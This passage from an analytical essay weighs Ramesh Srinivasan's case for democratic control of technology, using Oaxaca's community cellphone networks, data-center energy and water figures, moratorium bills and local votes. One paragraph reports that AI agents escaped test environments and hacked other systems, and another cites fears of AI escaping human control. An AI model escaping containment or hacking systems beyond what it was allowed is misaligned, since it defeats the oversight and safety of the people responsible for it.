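Roberto González, an anthropologist who had lived in Talea for more than two years in the 1990s, describes the town's cellphone network in IEEE Spectrum's *Building Your Own Cellphone Network Can Be Empowering, and Also Problematic*. The network started in March 2013, and more than 700 people subscribed in a town of 2,400. Calls to the United States cost about a tenth of the landline price. The system could handle only 11 calls at once, so the villagers voted to limit each call to five minutes.

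That vote is a good small example of what Srinivasan wants, because the people who used the technology understood its limits and set the rule themselves. But everyone can understand a shortage of phone lines, and few people could vote as knowledgeably on how a feed should weigh a friend's photograph against a news story.

The town's enthusiasm didn't last. The service failed whenever the electricity or the internet connection did, and residents came to think the people in charge were mismanaging it. Movistar, Mexico's second-largest mobile operator, had earlier turned the town down. In May 2014 it arrived with a brass band and four politicians from the party that had long dominated the state, one of whom declared the community network illegal. Village officials demanded the town's money back from the network. The municipality then took ownership of the local Movistar franchise and spent the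 repaid money on the company's antenna. The community network lost more than half its subscribers within months and closed in March 2019. Srinivasan's article introduces Talea as the first town to join and mentions none of this.

González puts only part of the blame on Movistar and the politicians. Many of Talea's teenagers went to high school in Oaxaca City, where they got used to mobile internet, and the old network offered only calls and texts. In SAPIENS's *Why a Mexican Village’s DIY Cellphone Network Matters*, he says they left it because they "want to be like you", meaning his students in Silicon Valley. He still thinks the experiment mattered because it opened the way for other villages, whose assemblies now debate the technology's effects. Some have set minimum ages for using a phone.

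Talea is a harder case for Srinivasan than any economist's objection. The town had the kind of control he wants for everyone and gave it up for a better product. He could answer that officials who stood to gain a franchise made part of the decision, and that Movistar came only after the villagers had proved there was a market. Both points are fair, but if people govern their own technology, some will choose to be a company's customers instead.

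### The network today

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) reported Marco Luna of TIC as saying that some other communities still run their original networks after ten years, and that these remain useful in some places even after faster 4G service arrives. But TIC has changed its model. In 2022 it launched a virtual operator, a phone company that rents capacity on another company's network instead of building towers. Sursiendo's *Telefonía con colores humanos* (2026) reports that the service now has more than 50 points of sale. The local groups that run it include a school in Oaxaca and community radio stations in Puebla, and they put the profits into a communal fund.

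Some of the people who run the arrangement worry about it and don't take the project's survival for granted. At a meeting in Puebla in September 2026, they discussed how their calls and data travel over the network of Altán Redes, a wholesale company in which the Mexican state is now the main partner. Many of them also work in their spare time, often without pay, for customers used to round-the-clock service.

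A cooperative in Puebla did the same. Its members put up a 2G antenna in 2020 and paused the project when Telcel, the country's largest operator, brought 4G to the area, according to El Cronista. They now run a virtual operator called Wiki Katat, which serves customers across Mexico and when they travel in the United States and Canada. Part of each payment goes to the local seller and part to community projects, including a nonprofit university.

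Users still control the business behind these services but no longer the infrastructure, which is a serious loss by Srinivasan's standards. But the new arrangement may be a better model for social networks than the village tower was. Altán's concession bars it from selling to the public, so it has to rent its capacity to other operators. This is close to the utility model, and a social network under the same obligation to rent capacity would allow cooperatives to run services on top of it.

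### Can democratic control work at a larger scale?

Srinivasan also cites M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people store and send money by phone. It has tens of millions of users and works on the cheapest handsets. Safaricom, Kenya's dominant mobile operator, runs it, and users don't vote on the fees. M-PESA supports his claim that important technology comes from outside Silicon Valley, but not his claim about democratic control. If anything, it is another case of a dominant company owning infrastructure that people can't easily avoid.

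TIC, by contrast, was democratic and very small. Facebook's products had about a million times as many users in 2021 as TIC had when Srinivasan described it, and an assembly in a town square won't scale to billions of people. The two examples leave him without a working model of a large democratic service, though they don't prove that large services have to be undemocratic.

Paul Gowder, a law professor at Northwestern University, addresses this problem in *The Networked Leviathan* (2023), which is about platforms in general rather than Srinivasan's work in particular. Gowder thinks companies govern badly partly because their executives know too little about the people they govern, and he wants ordinary users to take part in the companies' decisions. Srinivasan's plan for local journalists relies on a similar idea about knowledge, but it would give power to a small profession rather than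 to users in general.

Small expert boards and large councils of ordinary users differ in their risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry or the government instead of the public. A company can lobby a small board, and a government can fill it with allies. Large councils whose members change often would be harder to win over. But they would also know less about ranking software and would need the company's own engineers to explain it, which gives the company another way to influence them.

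Talea's experience suggests that participation alone is a weak defense. Hundreds of villagers had backed the network, but a few officials controlled the town's money and were working with the incumbent within about a year of the launch. The surviving networks also depend on officials. In 2016 Mexico's telecommunications regulator, the IFT, gave TIC the country's first two licenses for Indigenous use, which allowed it to serve at least 356 municipalities in five states, according to Global Voices. In November 2020 the IFT granted TIC a further 15-year concession for radio frequencies, which a government unfriendly to the project could decline to renew.

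The danger is greater with a social network, because a public body that can order Facebook to demote hateful posts could also order it to demote the opposition's posts. Srinivasan wants public-interest organizations, not ministers, to hold such powers, but a government can put pressure on private organizations too, as the FTC's investigation of NewsGuard shows. Fixed terms of office, published decisions and a right of appeal to the courts would make such pressure harder to apply. They would also slow the overseers down, which matters because the companies can rewrite their ranking software at any time.

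## How does he extend the critique to AI developers, and does it hold?

In February 2026 Srinivasan used a commentary in the Mercury News, a California newspaper, to extend his criticism of platforms to the companies that build AI. He wrote it with Emily Jacobi, the founder of Digital Democracy, a nonprofit whose board he sits on. UCLA lists the commentary under the title *AI is destroying our planet*.

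Jacobi and Srinivasan argue that AI companies take personal data without paying for it and use up energy, water and minerals at the public's expense. They see talk of superintelligence, AI that would be far better than people at almost everything, as cover for pursuing profit. They want companies to get consent before collecting data and to disclose the resources they use. They also want a halt to new data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

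Srinivasan had already made the complaint about data against Facebook and Google. The complaint about resources gives the public more leverage because a data center needs land, water and a grid connection, and local officials often have a say over these. By contrast, a company can change its feed overnight without telling anyone.

### Will AI use more energy than India?

Srinivasan repeated one of the article's claims at Web Summit Qatar in 2026, where he said that AI would use more energy than India by 2034. The comparison probably comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which projected that the world's data centers would use 1,580 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2034, about as much as India was using at the time.

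That projection covers all data centers, including those that store email and stream films. It also covers only electricity, while India burns a lot of coal, oil and firewood directly, so its total energy use is several times larger. India will also use more in 2034 than it does now.

Other projections are lower. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centers' electricity use would rise from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 1,200 TWh in 2035, with scenarios ranging from 700 to 1,700 TWh. If AI accounted for half of the central figure, it would use 600 TWh, well under half of India's present electricity use. AI may grow faster than the agency expected, but Srinivasan could better defend the claim that data centers might use as much electricity in 2034 as India did in 2024.

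Carbon emissions and water use are harder to measure. Alex de Vries-Gao, a Dutch researcher, estimated in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025 that AI would cause between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions that year and use between 312.5 and 764.6 billion liters of water. He couldn't measure either directly because companies don't report AI separately from the rest of their data center use. Instead, he estimated how much power the world's AI chips draw and applied carbon and water rates based on the companies' environmental reports. The upper figures are about two and a half times the lower ones, which is too wide a range to justify relying on a single number. This uncertainty is also a good reason to make companies disclose more.

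Local effects matter more to most people than world totals. In *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, Greenwood (2026) cites North Carolina's justice department as saying that Duke Energy expects data centers and other large users to account for more than 80% of the new demand it has to meet. If a utility spent $1 billion on power plants and lines for a data center and recovered the money equally from 2 million households, each household would pay $500 for something it doesn't use. This is the best version of the claim about public cost, and it doesn't depend on India.

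### Consent and the European example

Srinivasan told the BBC in early 2025 that "all of these large language models are trained using our personal data", in remarks UCLA collected. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do learn partly from what people post about themselves, but they also learn from encyclopedias, novels and computer code. As a result, many of the people who object are authors concerned more about copyright than privacy.

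Consent is even harder to arrange for AI training than on Facebook. A company that copies a public post may have no relationship with its writer, let alone with the friends the writer mentions, and it can't easily remove one post's influence from a finished model. In *AI for the People* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, whom Srinivasan informally advises, proposes an annual "data dividend" for every American. Equal payments would avoid the need to decide which friend owns a shared message. But they would address only the complaint about money, not the one about consent, because companies could still use people's data without asking.

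After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Srinivasan praised the European approach and hoped that Europe would produce standards "they can actually enforce". Europe has since moved toward such enforcement. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month.

He also applauded President Emmanuel Macron's call for more European investment in AI. That is hard to reconcile with Srinivasan's later demand for a halt, since European AI needs data centers too.

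### What DeepSeek did for $6 million

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed investors with models that performed close to OpenAI's at a reported cost of $6 million. Srinivasan called this "very, very profound". He contrasted it with Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that President Trump had just announced with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. He credited the open-source community for DeepSeek's success.

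The $6 million covers much less than he implied. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model counts 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. This covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Stargate is supposed to house the computers that train and run many models for years, so its budget isn't comparable to the cost of one training run.

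DeepSeek is also an odd company for Srinivasan to praise, since he wants communities to run their own technology. It grew out of a hedge fund, and its own staff built the models, though they drew on published research and shared much of theirs. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of its open-weight model, but the company didn't release the training data. Unlike the villagers of Oaxaca, DeepSeek's users had no assembly that made decisions.

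Srinivasan was right, though, that smaller spenders could stay close to the giants. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The Record reported in November that American companies using Chinese open-weight models included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

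This makes AI less like Facebook than Srinivasan's argument suggests. A business can switch models without persuading anyone else to switch, so network effects protect AI developers much less than they protect social networks. But future open models depend on developers choosing to release their weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in November 2026. Cheap models spread control over software, but anyone running a large open model for millions of people still has to rent or buy many chips, and control of that hardware remains concentrated.

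### The billionaires and the president

In early 2025, Srinivasan also told the BBC that the United States had "never seen so close a marriage" between the state and a few billionaires, and that these men controlled how people get their news. In March 2026 his website linked to *How wealthy tech entrepreneurs seek to shape politics, culture and the future*, a review in *Nature*, apparently by him, of Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*. According to Briefly's digest of the review, Silverman thinks the new development is that technology leaders not only defer to the president but openly advocate his most controversial policies.

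"Never" is doubtful. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compares the era of today's AI giants to the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when concentrated wealth corrupted American politics. Khanna makes the same comparison and adds that about 19 billionaires hold $3.3 trillion, equal to a tenth of what the country produces in a year. He also describes a favor to the industry, Trump's December 2025 executive order authorizing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

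The government and AI developers have had at least one bitter dispute. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company objected to domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Srinivasan's description fits some technology leaders much better than others, and the government's ability to punish a company this way shows that it is not merely subordinate to a few rich men.

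### Is superintelligence a cover story?

When Srinivasan dismisses talk of superintelligence, he could mean that it will not be built, or that companies use the prospect to avoid answering for what they do now. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

He sometimes leans toward the prediction. In Qatar he complained of technologies that treat human intelligence as correlation, "which is essentially pattern recognition and pattern matching". This is a fair rough account of how models learn, but it has been a poor guide to what they can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia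 Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science, starting from a proof that an unreleased Anthropic model had produced.

A model that still fails most freelance jobs is not superintelligent, and these results don't prove that superintelligence is coming. But anyone who expects pattern matching to stop producing improvements soon has the burden of proof.

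The accusation of evasion can be true however capable AI becomes, because a company might be right that superintelligence is near and still find the subject a convenient distraction from its water use. The profit motive is clear. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in what was billed as the biggest stock market debut ever, and the banks behind it were collecting $550 million in fees, according to *The Superintelligence Racket* in In These Times. In it, Alberto Toscano argues that the industry is holding the public to ransom as opposition to data centers grows.

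Profit doesn't make a warning insincere, however, and the companies' leaders have asked for rules, which would be odd if they were trying to avoid them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. Such a promise doesn't commit them to anything until someone else slows down. But Amodei went further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

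Those laws would make companies more accountable for dangerous models, but a company could obey them all and still keep each data center's water use secret. Srinivasan's suspicion is most convincing on present, measurable problems like water use, where companies have the figures and outsiders can only estimate them.

### Why Sanders wants a halt

Bernie Sanders, for whom Srinivasan campaigned in 2020, also wants a moratorium on data centers, but he takes the warnings about superintelligence seriously. In *We Need a Federal Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026), he cites environmental damage and lost jobs, and says experts fear AI could soon "escape human control". His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It also repeats forecasts by Elon Musk, Amodei and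 other executives, which are industry marketing if Srinivasan is right about the cover story.

Recent events give Sanders some support. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Such an escape is far from a catastrophe, but it is a failure of control, and the profit motive alone doesn't explain it away.

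The difference between the two men affects when a halt should end. A data center that runs on clean power and covers its own costs can go ahead if the problem is water and electricity bills, but it is just as dangerous as any other if the problem is losing control of AI.

Sanders's bill is meant to cover both. It would stop companies from building or upgrading any site used to develop or run AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that, among other conditions, required federal approval of AI products before release, ensured that workers shared in the gains and let communities reject data centers.

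In the meantime, the energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, emissions, noise and jobs. These reports would come close to the disclosure that Jacobi and Srinivasan want. They would also help answer the questions Srinivasan asked in Qatar about the tens of thousands of jobs that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised: "What jobs? Where?" The bill doesn't address consent beyond a general reference to privacy.

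A halt could also worsen concentration, because companies that already own data centers would keep them while newcomers couldn't build their own. Fukuyama similarly feared that privacy law would favor incumbents. The ban on upgrades would restrain the incumbents somewhat, but if demand kept rising, they could charge more for the capacity they had.

### The case against a moratorium

Opponents have criticized the politicians' proposals, not Srinivasan. The economist Matt Hasan, responding to Republican senator Josh Hawley's call for a moratorium, agreed that AI companies shouldn't pass their infrastructure costs on to ordinary customers. But he called a nationwide halt "a blunt and economically costly response" in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), and would instead make developers pay the extra costs of generating and transmitting their power.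 The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said Sanders's bill would "limit internet capacity" and "slow critical services", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

Hasan's objection is strong where the complaint is about money. In the $1 billion upgrade example, billing the data center spares each household its $500 without stopping anything. The objection is weaker on carbon, and it doesn't address the complaint about personal data.

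Khanna's position is close to Hasan's on this point. He wants technology companies to pay their full electricity bills, use renewable energy and cool their machines with less water. He also wants a federal agency to regulate AI the way other agencies regulate nuclear energy and aviation. But his seven principles for AI don't include a moratorium, and he writes that the point is "not to slow innovation". He calls himself an "AI democratist", neither an accelerationist nor a doomer. Srinivasan could accept nearly all of this program, but he has sided with Sanders on data centers.

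David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, objects more broadly to democratic control itself in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a response to an OpenAI white paper. He argues that officials, never "the people", govern on behalf of whichever coalition won the last election, and that a 50.1% majority poorly represents a common will. He cites the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as the act of particular officials with their own motives. He would leave most decisions to businesses, churches, families and other private associations, which can resist the state.

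This is a serious problem for Srinivasan, because if Trump and the technology billionaires are as close as he thinks, federal approval of AI products would give more power to one side of that alliance. McGarry's alternative relies on private companies to check the government. They can do so only when they are willing to oppose it, and Srinivasan complains that too many of them would rather please it. McGarry's argument is also weaker against publishing water figures or letting a town vote on what gets built next to it.

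### What voters and Congress did

Towns have been doing that. More than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). On November 3, 41 local measures in ten states involved data centers, and voters sided with restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

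One Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. It is the closest American equivalent to the village assemblies Srinivasan admires, although voters can only accept or refuse a project others designed. Trapnell lists the voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid. The results are good evidence that the complaint about resources persuades people, but little evidence of support for Srinivasan's views on personal data or superintelligence. A local ban may also just lead the developer to build the data center in the next county.

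Congress has moved more slowly. The Senate referred Sanders's bill to its Commerce Committee on March 25, 2026 (*To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the proposal had few supporters in Congress.

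Proposals to make data centers pay for their power have advanced further than proposals to stop them. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to open debate on a broad energy bill that would charge AI companies and developers for the power and grid improvements they need. The bill would also speed up federal approval of energy projects. Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey were among the Democrats who voted against advancing it.

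Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, starting in January. On November 17, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats called for the moratorium bill to pass (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then need either the signature of the president, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
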